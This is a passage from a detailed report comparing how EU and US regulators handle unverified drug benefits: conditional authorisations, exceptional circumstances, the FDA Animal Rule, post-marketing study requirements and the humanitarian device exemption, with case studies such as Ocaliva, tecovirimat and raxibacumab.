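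According to the EMA's own figures, 17 of the 57 completed obligations had received an extension, and companies submitted four of the 57 more than a month after the deadline then in force. Depending on how far these groups overlap, about 30% to 37% probably missed their original dates, which is well below 55%. But companies submitted another 33 within a month before or after the deadline. If about ten of those were slightly late, and Bloem and colleagues counted such short delays, the two analyses would nearly agree. The samples are not identical, so this is only a possible explanation for the gap.

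A five-year extension matters far more to a patient than a two-week delay. Adcetris, a lymphoma drug, received a five-year extension for one study because the disease is rare and patients could already get the drug outside the trial. Caprelsa, a thyroid cancer drug, received an extension almost as long. In its count of submissions, the EMA would class results that arrived by the new deadlines as on time.

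Some extensions have better reasons. The maker of the breast cancer drug Tyverb had to run a trial measuring how often cancer spread to the brain, but stopped it because this happened less often than expected. The EMA accepted combined data from three other trials and extended the deadline by about 19 months. The agency also argues that it sets strict deadlines and relaxes them only when a company gives a good reason, which may be fair to the company but still makes doctors wait longer for the answer.

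A company can also meet an obligation after the EMA has made it easier. Bloem and colleagues found 39 changes to 27 of the 69 obligations they studied, and four of the changes were substantial. In its report, the EMA says that slow recruitment and other difficulties led it to accept observational data in place of the planned studies for two medicines, Diacomit (for a severe form of epilepsy) and Intelence (for HIV). Observational data may not settle whether the drug caused an improvement.

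Bloem and colleagues also linked changes with the use of conditional authorisation as a rescue option, when the evidence is insufficient for a standard authorisation. In 16 of the EMA's 30 cases, the original application did not propose a conditional authorisation. A company that expected its research to be finished may have less time to plan the follow-up studies well.

Cherla and colleagues report that 39 of the 45 cancer drugs gained permanent authorisation, including 24 of the 30 with unfinished or delayed requirements. Only 12 of the 45 drugs had conditional authorisations. For most of the others, "permanent" meant that they had passed the routine five-year renewal of a standard authorisation. The finding therefore shows that late studies rarely prevented permanent authorisation for cancer drugs in general, but it doesn't show that companies could ignore their specific obligations and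 still get a standard authorisation. Three drugs, including Caprelsa, still had conditional authorisations, so the annual system had kept at least some drugs from moving to standard authorisation.

Their study also shows how little the public can learn about the promised research. Only 28 of the 75 descriptions of new studies gave a main endpoint. Public documents specified overall survival as the main endpoint for just one of the 27 trials required for conditionally authorised drugs. The EMA, which could also use unpublished documents, counted nine such studies among 37 for cancer drugs. Its count included studies already under way, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a doctor who reads the published obligation often can't tell whether the study will answer the question.

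### Ocaliva

The EMA's report noted that, whenever companies had completed their obligations, the further data had so far confirmed a positive benefit-risk balance. That record partly reflected the report's timing. In the following six months, the CHMP recommended six medicines for conditional authorisation, including Ocaliva and the cancer drug Lartruvo. The Commission later revoked both of those authorisations after confirmatory trials failed.

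Ocaliva treats primary biliary cholangitis, an autoimmune disease that gradually destroys the liver's bile ducts and can cause liver failure. Philpott reports in *Advanz Pharma’s liver disease drug pulled from European market after court hearing* that the drug received conditional authorisation in 2016 while the company collected more data. The main confirmatory trial compared it with a placebo and did not show that it prevented death or worsening of the disease.

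The Commission asked for a special review under Article 20 of the main EU medicines regulation instead of waiting for the next annual renewal, according to the EMA's *Ocaliva*. In June 2024, the CHMP recommended revoking the authorisation because it no longer considered that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the Commission did so on 30 August.

Advanz Pharma, which sold Ocaliva outside the United States, went to court on 3 September. The next day, the president of the EU's General Court temporarily suspended the revocation, so the drug stayed on the market. Lawyers cited in Pink Sheet's *Ocaliva* say that a company seeking such an order has to show a risk of serious and irreparable harm. In late November the court declined to extend the suspension, without deciding whether the revocation was lawful. ADVANZ PHARMA's *The conditional marketing authorisation for OCALIVA® across the EU and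 EEA* (2024) announced that the revocation had taken effect.

The removal therefore took about five months from the CHMP's recommendation, including almost three months of court protection. Pepaxto's removal in the United States took about seven months from the FDA's proposal. The two periods are only roughly comparable, because the CHMP had to complete its review before making a recommendation.

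Revoking an authorisation can be hard because patients may lack another treatment, which is also why the Commission granted it early. According to pharmaphorum's *Advanz Pharma's bid to keep Ocaliva on EU market fails*, revoking Ocaliva's authorisation left patients without a second-line treatment, meaning one for people whom the usual drug doesn't help enough. Pink Sheet's *Advanz Pharma’s Ocaliva Loses EU Conditional Marketing Authorization* reports that the company planned to keep supplying some patients through compassionate use or named-patient arrangements, which provide a medicine without a normal authorisation.

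### Lapsing and withdrawal

A conditional authorisation in the EU expires unless the company applies to renew it each year. The company has to report annually on its obligations and persuade the EMA again that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. In the United States, a drug with accelerated approval stays on the market if the FDA does nothing, even if its trial is years late, and the FDA has to make the case for withdrawal.

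The practical difference is smaller than this suggests. Once a company has applied for renewal, its authorisation stays valid until the Commission decides. Renewal also depends mainly on whether the benefits still seem to outweigh the risks, so an authorisation can be renewed before the company has finished the study. Vectibix remained conditional for seven years this way, while the EMA added two obligations and extended others.

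Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, had a conditional authorisation for even longer. The company ran the study the EMA had required, but in November 2016 the CHMP concluded that the results did not provide comprehensive data confirming a positive benefit-risk balance. The CHMP could have recommended against renewal, but it recommended a new obligation to produce more data instead. The Commission refused to renew the authorisation in March 2025, more than ten years after granting it. Eteplirsen has also been on the American market for ten years without a confirmed benefit, so annual renewal did not spare European patients a similarly long wait.

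A yearly deadline still makes it harder for a company to abandon its research quietly, because it must explain its progress in the next application. The deadline is less effective when a company keeps working but the evidence remains ambiguous. The EMA must then decide whether to allow another study, and patients who already take the drug may strongly want it to stay available.

### The 2026 reform

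The EU has just rewritten its medicines law. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a European network for research on children's medicines, gives the timetable. The European Parliament gave final approval on 25 November 2026, and the EU published Regulation 2026/2648 and a related directive on 3 December. Both enter into force on 23 December, but most provisions apply only from December 2028.

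As negotiated, the reform keeps conditional authorisations and their specific obligations, but a company would renew every year for only the first three years and every two years after that. This saves work for companies and regulators, but it reduces scrutiny of the medicines whose evidence is taking longest to arrive. Of the 11 conversions in the EMA's ten-year report, six took more than three years.

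The negotiated text also lets companies seek conditional authorisation for a new use of a medicine already on the market. Marcal noted in 2023 that the route was open only to new medicines. Cancer drugs often gain further uses after their first approval, so the change could considerably increase the number of declared gaps.

Another change affects standard authorisations. If there is substantial doubt about whether a surrogate endpoint predicts the expected health outcome, the EMA can recommend requiring the company to substantiate the clinical benefit after authorisation. This could lead to the declaration of gaps that an American regular approval would leave undeclared, but the provision applies only "where appropriate", so its effect will depend on how often the EMA uses it.

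## Medicines approved although full evidence can never be gathered

Conditional authorisation only makes sense if the company can finish the missing studies, and no company can do that for a smallpox treatment. Vaccination had eradicated the disease by 1980, so there are no patients for a trial, and deliberately infecting volunteers would be unethical. Governments still want to stockpile a treatment in case the virus returns.

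The European Union and the United States each have a route for approving medicines for which full evidence can never be gathered. Regulators accept that they cannot verify an important property for now, and they rely on indirect evidence without counting on a later study to settle the question.

### Exceptional circumstances in the EU

The EU's route, authorisation under exceptional circumstances, dates from 1995, eleven years before conditional authorisation. The main EU directive on medicines, in the part headed *Placing on the Market*, requires the company to show that it cannot provide comprehensive data on efficacy and safety "for objective, verifiable reasons". The EMA's *Exceptional circumstances* gives the accepted grounds:

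- The disease is too rare. PharmTech (2026) reports a positive opinion under exceptional circumstances for Xolremdi, a treatment for an ultra-rare inherited immune disorder called WHIM syndrome.
- Nobody can collect full information, for instance because science offers no way to do it.
- Collecting the information would be unethical.

The authorisation lasts five years and is renewable. According to the EMA's *Annual re-assessment*, the agency reviews the medicine's benefits and risks every year, along with any specific obligations on the company. These obligations can reduce the uncertainty but normally can't remove it. A standard authorisation requires complete data, and a company qualifies for this route by showing that it can't provide them. According to *Trends in orphan medicinal products approvals in the European Union between 2010–2022*, such an authorisation is therefore not expected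 to become a standard one.

These medicines are also under additional monitoring, so their leaflets carry a black triangle and regulators watch more closely for side effects. The triangle is a poor way to declare the evidence gap, because many medicines with ordinary authorisations carry it too.

### Tecovirimat

Tecovirimat is an antiviral for smallpox and related infections, including mpox. The EMA authorised it on animal evidence because the viruses rarely circulated in people. In one experiment on monkeys infected with the mpox virus, all the untreated monkeys died. Among the treated monkeys, 83% survived when treatment began four days after infection and 50% when it began six days after.

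Mpox then spread widely enough for the World Health Organization to declare two international emergencies, and researchers were finally able to test the drug on patients, in four randomised, placebo-controlled trials. The EMA reports that tecovirimat did not heal the skin lesions faster in any of them, and that it did not relieve pain or clear the virus sooner. In March 2026 the CHMP recommended ending its use for mpox, and the EMA's *Tecovirimat SIGA* shows that the case has since reached the European Commission's final decision.

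The recommendation left the smallpox use in place. The EMA argues that smallpox follows a different course, so the mpox trials may not predict how well the drug would work against it. Patients in the trials also started treatment late, on average six to nine days after symptoms began, whereas the drug had worked in animals when given within four days of exposure. The one trial with final results had too few deaths to show whether the drug improved survival, as it had in the monkeys.

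These are fair reasons not to treat the trials as settling whether the drug works against smallpox. But people in a smallpox outbreak might also reach a doctor only after the rash appears, and the same delay would then make the drug less likely to work. According to Medical Brief, Marco Cavaleri, the EMA's head of biological health threats and vaccines, said before the review that he "would have had a problem" recommending approval given the new results.

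### How these authorisations turned out

Manellari, Musazzi and colleagues, in *Marketing authorisations for unmet medical needs*, traced 51 medicines, excluding vaccines, that were authorised under exceptional circumstances from January 2002 to November 2022. Twelve had converted to standard authorisations, all of them first authorised between 2002 and 2007. Until 2006 the EU had no conditional route, so it also used exceptional circumstances for medicines whose trials were merely unfinished. Zevalin, a lymphoma drug, had results from two trials with 197 patients when the EU authorised it in 2004, and it converted after a randomised trial in 414 patients, so the word "exceptional" had made its evidence gap sound more permanent than it was.

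Companies had given up or lost seven of the 51 authorisations, four of them for commercial reasons. The company behind Glybera, a gene therapy, chose not to renew, and the maker of Onsenal did not meet its obligations. Only Xigris, a treatment for severe sepsis, left the market because of poor efficacy. The EU had authorised it in 2002 and renewed the authorisation in 2007 while asking for more evidence. A new placebo-controlled trial found no significant reduction in deaths, and the company withdrew the drug in 2011.

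Manellari and colleagues conclude that the route preserves a positive balance of benefits and risks. The small number of failures only weakly supports this conclusion, because the trials that might show a medicine failing cannot be run.

Still, the evidence behind many of these medicines is better than the name of the route suggests. *A Review of Exceptional Circumstances Marketing Authorisations*, by Marjenberg, Teague and Skeldon, examined 28 treatments, most of them for genetic disorders. For 15 of the 28, the main studies included at least one randomised trial, nearly always with a placebo group. For those medicines, what cannot be verified may be narrower, such as whether the benefit lasts.

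### The Animal Rule in the United States

The American route grew out of preparations for chemical warfare. In the 1980s, US Army animal studies suggested that pyridostigmine, an old drug for a muscle disease, could protect against the nerve agent soman. *FDA Experience with Medical Countermeasures under the Animal Rule* (Aebersold, 2011) recounts that in 1988 the FDA told the Army it had no way to approve a drug on animal studies. Instead, before the Gulf War, the agency waived the requirement for informed consent, and soldiers took pyridostigmine under orders as an experimental drug. Veterans' groups later blamed the experimental drugs for chronic illnesses, although a National Academy of Sciences committee found too little evidence to establish a cause.

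The FDA issued the Animal Rule in May 2002, the year after letters containing anthrax killed five people. *New Drug and Biological Drug Products* (2002), which sets out the rule, covers treatments for serious conditions caused by lethal or permanently disabling biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agents. A company can use the rule only if exposing volunteers would be unethical and nobody has been able to run a trial after an accident or attack. The rule does not apply if the drug could qualify for another route, such as accelerated approval. The company must still show in people that the drug is safe.

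Animal studies can then establish effectiveness on four conditions:

- Scientists understand reasonably well how the agent harms the body and how the drug prevents or reduces the harm.
- The drug works in more than one species likely to respond as humans would. One species is enough if it is a sufficiently well-characterised model for predicting the human response.
- The studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people want, generally survival or the prevention of serious illness.
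- Data from animals and people allow the choice of an effective human dose.

The company must also write plain-language information for patients, explaining that for ethical or practical reasons the approval rests on effectiveness studies in animals alone. Patients should receive this information before the drug "if possible". The FDA means those words literally, so inconvenience is not a valid reason for failing to do so. The agency had planned to require packs with a patient leaflet attached for drugs that people take themselves, but dropped the idea because bulkier packs could slow distribution in an emergency.

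Finally, the application must include a plan for studying the drug in people. The company must carry out the study diligently once an emergency makes it feasible and ethical, though the FDA does not expect it to send investigators into areas of exposure. If the study fails to confirm the benefit, or the company neglects it, the FDA can withdraw the approval after a hearing. Unlike a confirmatory trial, this study has no due date, and the emergency it depends on may never happen.

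### Raxibacumab

Anthrax bacteria release a toxin that antibiotics do not remove. In the 2001 attacks, 11 people developed anthrax from inhaled spores, and five died despite intensive care and several antibiotics. Raxibacumab is an antibody that sticks to protective antigen, the part of the toxin that lets it enter cells. *Approval of Raxibacumab for the Treatment of Inhalation Anthrax* (Tsai and Morris, 2015) describes how the drug's maker, Human Genome Sciences, met the four conditions.

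In the main experiments, researchers exposed rabbits and monkeys to about 200 times the dose of spores that kills half of animals. None of the untreated animals survived. Among those treated with the dose later approved for people, 44% of the rabbits and 64% of the monkeys lived.

But doctors would also give a patient antibiotics, and antibiotics alone saved nearly all the animals when treatment began early, so these experiments couldn't show whether raxibacumab added any benefit. In October 2009 the FDA's advisers voted 16 to 7 that the animal evidence predicted a response in people, and 17 to 6 that the agency should ask for evidence of a benefit beyond that of antibiotics.

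Researchers then delayed treatment in a new experiment to resemble the 2001 cases more closely. They exposed 180 rabbits to spores and waited 84 hours, by which time 76 were well enough to enter the comparison. Of the 37 rabbits given only an antibiotic, 24 survived (65%), compared with 32 of the 39 (82%) also given raxibacumab. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second advisory committee nevertheless voted overwhelmingly that the combination would benefit patients, and the FDA approved the drug in December 2012.

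The agency had also worried about brain lesions, which were more common and more severe in treated animals that died than in untreated ones. The company ran further studies to find the cause. These studies and the work on later treatment added two years and more than $10 million to development.

The human evidence came from healthy volunteers. According to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Expert Panel Meetings*, 333 adults received the recommended dose, and most side effects were mild to moderate and soon passed. Researchers also measured the level of antibody in volunteers' blood, which halves every 20 to 22 days according to *Pharmacokinetic and Pharmacodynamic Considerations for the Use of Monoclonal Antibodies*. The FDA could compare these levels with those in animals to judge whether the human dose was large enough.

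| Question | Source of the answer | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it block the toxin? | Human and mouse cells | Yes |
| Does it save infected animals by itself? | Rabbits and monkeys | Yes, 44% and 64% survived, compared with none |
| Does it add to antibiotics? | Rabbits treated late | Probably, 82% survived, compared with 65% |
| Is it safe? | 333 healthy adults | Mostly mild to moderate side effects |
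| Does it save people with anthrax? | Inference from all of the above | Unknown |

The inference also extends to children, whom the approval covers although the volunteers were adults, and to seriously ill people, who may react differently from healthy people. According to *Development of Effective Medical Countermeasures Against the Main Biowarfare Agents*, by the end of 2024 doctors had given only one of the three anthrax antitoxins approved in the United States to a group of infected patients, and it was not the one discussed here.

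GlaxoSmithKline, which bought Human Genome Sciences in 2012, gave the FDA a plan for studying raxibacumab in any future cases. Every patient in the study would receive the drug, so there would be no comparison group. Doctors would learn a good deal about its safety and blood levels, but they might not be able to tell whether the antibody or the antibiotics had saved the survivors.

### What regulators accept in place of direct proof

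In an ordinary approval, the company doesn't have to explain why its drug works. The FDA notes that quinine and the first smallpox vaccine came into use before scientists accepted that germs cause disease. The Animal Rule does require an explanation, because someone has to judge whether a result in rabbits will hold in people.

In 2003, pyridostigmine became the first drug approved under the rule. It protected monkeys and guinea pigs well against soman but did little for rats and rabbits. Rats and rabbits have high levels of an enzyme that binds soman, so they already have some protection and the drug adds little. Judging by human levels of the enzyme, people would probably respond more like monkeys and guinea pigs. The FDA therefore had a reason to trust the favourable results beyond the fact that they supported the drug.

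Regulators also look for several indirect tests that could have failed separately. When a commenter on the draft rule argued that repeated studies in one species should be enough, the FDA replied that repetition shows whether the animal result is real, while a second species helps show whether it is relevant to humans. The rule does not always require a second species. In 2006 the FDA approved Cyanokit, a cyanide antidote, mainly on the basis of one placebo-controlled study in dogs, though French doctors had already used it on poisoned patients.

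*A Review of the Efficacy of FDA-Approved B. anthracis Anti-Toxin Agents* (Couse, Cui and colleagues, 2021) covers 23 animal experiments that combined one of the three anthrax antitoxins with antibiotics. Only one experiment found a significant benefit, but the pooled results suggested that antitoxins cut the risk of death by about a third, with similar effects in rabbits and monkeys.

Agreement between experiments is less reassuring if they share a weakness. Only five of the 23 experiments appeared to be blinded, and none included the fluids and blood-pressure drugs that a patient in intensive care would receive. Couse and colleagues partly filled that gap by giving dogs this care along with raxibacumab, and the drug still helped. However, they had given the dogs anthrax toxin rather than live bacteria. No experiment combined the infection, antibiotics, antitoxin and intensive care, which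 is the situation a doctor would face.

Restricting a drug's use limits the harm if the inference from animals to people is wrong. The Animal Rule lets the FDA confine a drug to certain hospitals or require medical follow-up, but only when safety requires it. The agency agreed with a critic that it should not restrict a drug merely because the evidence came from animals. Raxibacumab is approved only to treat anthrax in combination with antibiotics, and to prevent it when other options are unavailable or unsuitable.

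EU law requires a reassessment of benefits and risks every year, while the Animal Rule does not. A review can achieve little without new evidence, but it gives the regulator a regular occasion to check whether the missing study has become possible. The restriction on tecovirimat, however, came from a special review that the Commission requested, as it had also done for Ocaliva.

### The dispute over animal evidence

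Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the FDA. In 1997 Paul Leber, who headed the division reviewing pyridostigmine, rejected the Army's attempt to win accelerated approval for the drug. The Army relied on a blood measurement that animal studies had linked to protection. Leber argued that no reasonable person could predict a benefit from such a measurement until human studies had shown that it predicted one. For a nerve agent, such studies would require exposing people to the poison, which would be unethical.

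Robert Temple, a more senior official, objected to what he took to be an absolute ban on animal evidence, though he agreed that the Army had not yet made its case. Leber answered that he had never said "never", only that extrapolating from animals to people was imprudent. Temple supported approval in 2003, when he considered the enzyme explanation good enough.

The FDA concedes much of Leber's point. In the Animal Rule itself, it acknowledges "countless examples" of treatments that helped animals and then failed in people. It answers that the four conditions limit the rule to cases where the inference is safest. This argument has some merit. Anthrax kills rabbits, monkeys and people in similar ways, and survival means the same thing in all of them, whereas an animal model of depression is much further from the human illness.

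The conditions address timing less well. Researchers know exactly when they infected an animal and can treat it on schedule. One of the FDA's advisers on raxibacumab pointed out that people in a disaster would probably arrive for treatment a week or more after exposure. The tecovirimat trials suggest this worry is justified. Adding another species would not help if researchers again treated the animals early.

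Another critic argued that the words "FDA approved" would mislead patients into assuming that someone had tested the drug on humans. The critic wanted such drugs to remain officially experimental, with some of the usual requirements waived in an emergency. The FDA agreed that the label would mislead patients without an explanation, so it required one. It did not accept experimental status as the solution. One problem with that status is that people may be given a drug anyway, as soldiers in the Gulf War were given pyridostigmine although approval had been withheld, and without the right to refuse that experimental subjects normally have.

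## Post-marketing requirements and commitments in the United States

Confirmatory trials and Animal Rule studies are a small part of the research that the FDA requires after approval. At the end of September 2024, 1,636 required studies were open, only 131 of them under accelerated approval or the Animal Rule. Nearly all the rest examined side effects or use in children. Companies also had 386 open studies that they had agreed to do but were not legally required to do. These figures come from the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for fiscal year 2024, published in April 2026.

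A post-marketing requirement is a study that US law or regulation obliges a company to do after approval. A post-marketing commitment is one that the company agrees to in writing without being obliged to. The FDA can impose a requirement on four grounds:

- Safety. The study assesses a known serious risk, follows up signs of one, or looks for one that the data suggest may exist.
- Children. The drug is ready for adults, but its label lacks adequate information for children.
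- Accelerated approval. The study is the confirmatory trial.
- The Animal Rule. The study takes place only in an emergency.

The agency's power to require studies on safety grounds comes from a 2007 law, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. Before then, it could request most safety studies but not require them. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* (Wallach, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that about 90% of post-marketing studies from 1990 to 2004 were voluntary. Requirements now far outnumber commitments, averaging 299 a year since fiscal 2018, compared with 84. Commitments can still cover other questions, such as how long a drug keeps working.

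The results of required studies often change what doctors are told about a drug. *FDA Is Issuing More Postmarketing Requirements, but Challenges with Oversight Persist* (2016), a review by the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, covers 108 requirements that companies fulfilled in fiscal 2014. Findings from 58 of them led the FDA to act, nearly always by requesting a label change.

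### How the FDA records a promised study

The letter that sets up a study describes it and gives its milestones, normally the dates for submitting the final protocol, completing the study and submitting the final report. The description can contain very little detail. Wallach and colleagues looked at 33 commitments to run new clinical trials. Half of the descriptions had 42 words or fewer, and only one gave the number of patients.

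Each year, around the anniversary of the drug's approval, the company reports on its progress. The FDA checks the report and publishes the study's status in a searchable database, using seven words:

| Status | Meaning | How the FDA counts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pending | The study has not begun, and its planned start date has not passed | Open, on schedule |
| Ongoing | The study is keeping to its original schedule or is ahead of it | Open, on schedule |
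| Submitted | The company has sent a final report, and the FDA has not yet ruled on it | Open, on schedule |
| Delayed | The study is behind its original schedule | Open, off schedule |
| Terminated | The company stopped the study early and has not sent a final report | Open, off schedule |
| Fulfilled | The FDA has agreed that the company met the terms | Closed |
| Released | The FDA has excused the company from the study | Closed |

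Some of these categories are more generous than their names suggest. If a final report arrives three years late, the study moves from "delayed" to "submitted" and counts as on schedule again. Under the FDA's staff manual, *Responsibilities for Tracking, Monitoring, and Communicating the Status of Postmarketing Requirements* (2026), a study also stops being "delayed" if it misses one milestone but gets back on schedule in the next phase. When the FDA extends the deadline for a paediatric study, it treats the new date as the original one. "Fulfilled" means only that the company did the research, so a study that finds a serious danger can fulfil a requirement.

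The records also depend on companies sending their reports. In fiscal 2024, the FDA did not receive 12% of the reports due for drugs (62 of 537) or 18% of those due for biologics such as vaccines and antibodies (39 of 213). Two years earlier the shares were 7% and 4%, according to PharmTech (2024). When a report is missing, the FDA relies on the latest information it has, so a study that has fallen behind may still appear as "ongoing".

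### Mostly on schedule, mostly unfulfilled

The FDA reported that 70% of open requirements (1,147 of 1,636) and 80% of open commitments (307 of 386) were on schedule in fiscal 2024. The on-schedule requirements included 616 that had not started. Excluding those, 48% of the remaining open requirements were off schedule. A trade press report, *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026), misdescribed the on-schedule studies as "submitted on time".

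The studies that the FDA set up in fiscal 2018 give a better idea of what eventually happens. This is where they stood six to seven years later:

| Status in September 2024 | 316 requirements | 100 commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fulfilled | 35% | 69% |
| Released | 20% | 13% |
| Delayed | 24% | 10% |
| Pending, ongoing or submitted | 21% | 8% |

Most open requirements can be on schedule even though most of the 2018 requirements remain unfulfilled, because the open ones include many new studies that have had little time to fall behind. Of the 252 requirements that the FDA set in fiscal 2024, 220 were still pending and only two were delayed.

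The FDA also writes that most requirements from the earlier years were fulfilled, and gives as its example 2018, when 35% of the requirements set that year were fulfilled. Fulfilled was the most common status for those requirements, but 35% is well short of a majority, and no later year exceeded 40%. Some of the unfinished studies were not yet due, however, because research can take many years, especially in children.

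The FDA uses the word "released" for requirements that ended for very different reasons. In fiscal 2024 it closed 237 requirements. Companies had fulfilled 156, the FDA replaced 19 with revised requirements, and it released companies from the other 62 because the study was no longer feasible or the drug had been withdrawn. The HHS Office of Inspector General broke down in more detail 140 releases among requirements set from 2008 to 2014: the study was not feasible in 55 cases, another study had superseded it in 49, the FDA no longer needed it in 27, and the drug was no longer marketed in 9.

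If the FDA no longer needs a study, patients may have lost nothing. If another study has replaced it, the question is still open but has a new deadline. If the study turns out not to be feasible, the evidence gap may be permanent even though the drug is still on sale. In all three cases, the study leaves the count of open requirements and, a year later, disappears from the public database.

### Why companies fulfil more of their voluntary commitments

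Companies fulfilled 69% of the commitments from 2018 but only 35% of the requirements, possibly because the commitments were easier studies. Wallach and colleagues found that 82% of the 331 commitments for drugs approved from 2009 to 2012 fell into a group made up mainly of manufacturing and quality studies, and only 10% were new clinical trials.

But the FDA leaves manufacturing commitments out of its fulfilment figures. Of the 89 commitments that companies had to report on publicly, 30% were new clinical trials, compared with 25% of the requirements for drugs approved in the same years. So if commitments are easier to fulfil, it is not because a smaller share of them are trials.

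The trials themselves may have been less demanding. The new trials that companies had committed to and publicly registered lasted a median of only 1.6 months. For another 17% of the reportable commitments, companies just had to finish trials already under way or submit their results.

Paediatric requirements provide clearer evidence that companies complete harder studies less often. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) followed 222 studies due by the end of 2024. Companies had completed 55% of them, and only 24% by the original deadline. They completed 71% of the studies that mainly measured how the body handles a drug, but 47% of those that tested whether it works.

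Paediatric studies also account for much of the difference in punctuality between requirements and commitments:

| Type of study | Open | Off schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paediatric requirements | 620 | 252 (41%) |
| Safety requirements | 885 | 218 (25%) |
| Accelerated approval requirements | 113 | 19 (17%) |
| Animal Rule requirements | 18 | 0 |
| Commitments | 386 | 79 (20%) |

Without the paediatric studies, 23% of open requirements would be off schedule, close to the 20% for commitments. The FDA doesn't publish fulfilment rates by legal ground, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 35% and 69% would also disappear.

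Companies can also turn down commitments they don't expect to keep, which they can't do with requirements. The commitments are therefore partly a selection of studies that companies were willing and able to do, so their higher fulfilment rate does not show that the FDA would get more research done by making its requirements voluntary.

Delays in paediatric research may also give doctors too favourable a picture. McGonigle and colleagues studied changes to drug labels and found that approvals for use in children came an average of 5.7 years after the original approval, while information that a drug had not proved safe or beneficial in children took 8.3 years. In the meantime, doctors often prescribe adult medicines to children.

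### The backlog review

Before the 2007 law, the FDA often didn't know which studies companies had finished. In its report for fiscal 2005, published in the Federal Register, it listed 65% of open drug studies as pending and only 2% as delayed. Annual reports were overdue for 47% of the drug applications with open studies, although this count included some applications whose companies had agreed on a different due date with the agency.

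Congress told the FDA to review each year all the studies that were open when the law passed. There were 1,636, coincidentally the same as the number of open requirements in 2024. The agency hired the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton to go through the files for nearly all of these studies, and the FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* page gives the results.

The agency's records had listed 63% of the studies as pending, but the consultants found that only 14% were. Companies had sent final reports for 36% that were awaiting a decision and had fulfilled another 14%, so the agency already had a final report for many of the apparent evidence gaps. The consultants also found that 15% of the studies were delayed, about twice the share in the records.

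According to *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, the number of fulfilled studies at the FDA's drug centre rose from 209 in the first review to 701 in the third, in fiscal 2010. Over the same period, the number of reports awaiting a decision fell from 565 to 197, so much of the early progress probably came from FDA staff working through reports that companies had already sent. Delayed studies hardly changed, from 225 to 223, and then fell to 73 by fiscal 2014.

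By the end of 2024, 98% of the backlog was closed. The FDA had released companies from a quarter of the studies, and 18 were still delayed seventeen years after the law passed. Better tracking quickly corrected the records and got existing reports read, but how much new research it produced is harder to say, because companies would have finished some of the studies anyway.

Tracking the requirements also takes continued effort. In fiscal 2014, the HHS Office of Inspector General found 63 open requirements whose status the FDA had last updated in fiscal 2012 or earlier. About a fifth of the company reports lacked the study's identification number, and the FDA's computer system could not alert staff to overdue reports. The FDA has since introduced a standard form for company reports.

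### Penalties and how often the FDA uses them

The penalties apply to requirements, since no law obliges a company to carry out a commitment. If a company misses a milestone for a required safety study without good cause, the FDA can declare the drug misbranded, which is a violation of the law, and can impose a fine. Slow recruitment can count as a good cause. The agency can withdraw an approval over a neglected confirmatory trial or Animal Rule study, but not over a missing paediatric study, for which it couldn't seek fines either until February 2026.

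Paediatric requirements, which had the weakest penalties, also have the worst record of delay. But companies keep to schedule about as well on commitments, which have no such penalties, as on other requirements, so the paediatric record does not by itself show that tougher penalties work.

The FDA has mostly relied on letters to enforce these requirements. The HHS Office of Inspector General counted 32 noncompliance letters and memos for the 1,256 drug requirements that the FDA set from fiscal 2008 to 2014. Twenty-two of them concerned paediatric studies. The FDA imposed no fines and sent only one formal warning letter, after writing to the company seven times over almost two years. It closed the case a year later, after deciding that the company had dealt with the violations.

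Some later cases were also about safety studies. *FDA Warns Company for Failing to Complete Postmarket Requirement* (Brennan, 2019) describes a warning letter to Lymol Medical, which had not completed a study of lead in its sterile talc powder. The FDA already knew that such talc could contain lead. RAPS reported another case, in which Perrigo argued that a required study of its testosterone gel would be an "undue financial burden". The FDA did not accept this as good cause and considered the gel misbranded.

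FDA noncompliance letters about late paediatric studies don't seem to have achieved much. *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* (McGonigle and Bourgeois, 2025) followed 137 studies for drugs approved from 2015 to 2019. Sixty-five fell behind schedule, and the FDA sent letters about nine of those. Seven of the nine were still delayed a median of about four years after the letter. The FDA can send these letters only after a company misses its final deadline, when a study has been delayed for years. The letters therefore probably go to the hardest cases.

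Congress strengthened the penalties in February 2026. The FDA can now seek fines and criminal penalties over a missing paediatric study if the company has not acted with due diligence. It must first send the company a letter and give it 45 days to respond. The FDA must also list any penalties in its reports to Congress, which will make it easier to see whether the agency uses the new power.

Harsher penalties may harm patients. In *The Dark Side of PREA*, a law blog post, Karst (2026) argues that paediatric studies can cost enough to make a profitable drug unprofitable. The new penalties don't apply once a company stops selling the drug, so some companies might withdraw a medicine that adults still use. Karst also describes a possible loophole. Generic drugs are exempt from the paediatric rules, so a company could seek approval for a generic copy of its own drug, give up the original approval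 and sell the copy under the same brand name. Karst knows of no company that has done this.

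## The humanitarian device exemption and the Wingspan stent

Under the humanitarian device exemption, a company doesn't have to prove that its device is effective, either before or after approval. By contrast, a company that owes the FDA a post-marketing study may finish it late, but the study is on a list with a due date. Congress created the exemption in 1990, and by September 2019 the FDA had approved 76 devices under it, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA provides transparency and clarity on the HDE pathway* (2019).

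### Probable benefit in place of proof

The maker of a high-risk device normally has to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Under the exemption, the maker only has to show that the risks are not unreasonable and that the probable benefit outweighs them. In the FDA's *Humanitarian Device Exemption (HDE) Program* (2019), a benefit counts as probable when the agency can "reasonably conclude that patients are likely to benefit". This is a higher standard than the one for starting a clinical trial, which can go ahead when nobody knows whether participants are likely to benefit.

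The evidence may include animal studies, engineering tests and computer models. The FDA recognises that few or no patients may have used the device. Its reviewers weigh the same factors as in an ordinary approval but expect more uncertainty, especially when the disease is very rare. They look for uncertainty caused by small samples, short follow-up and surrogate measures.

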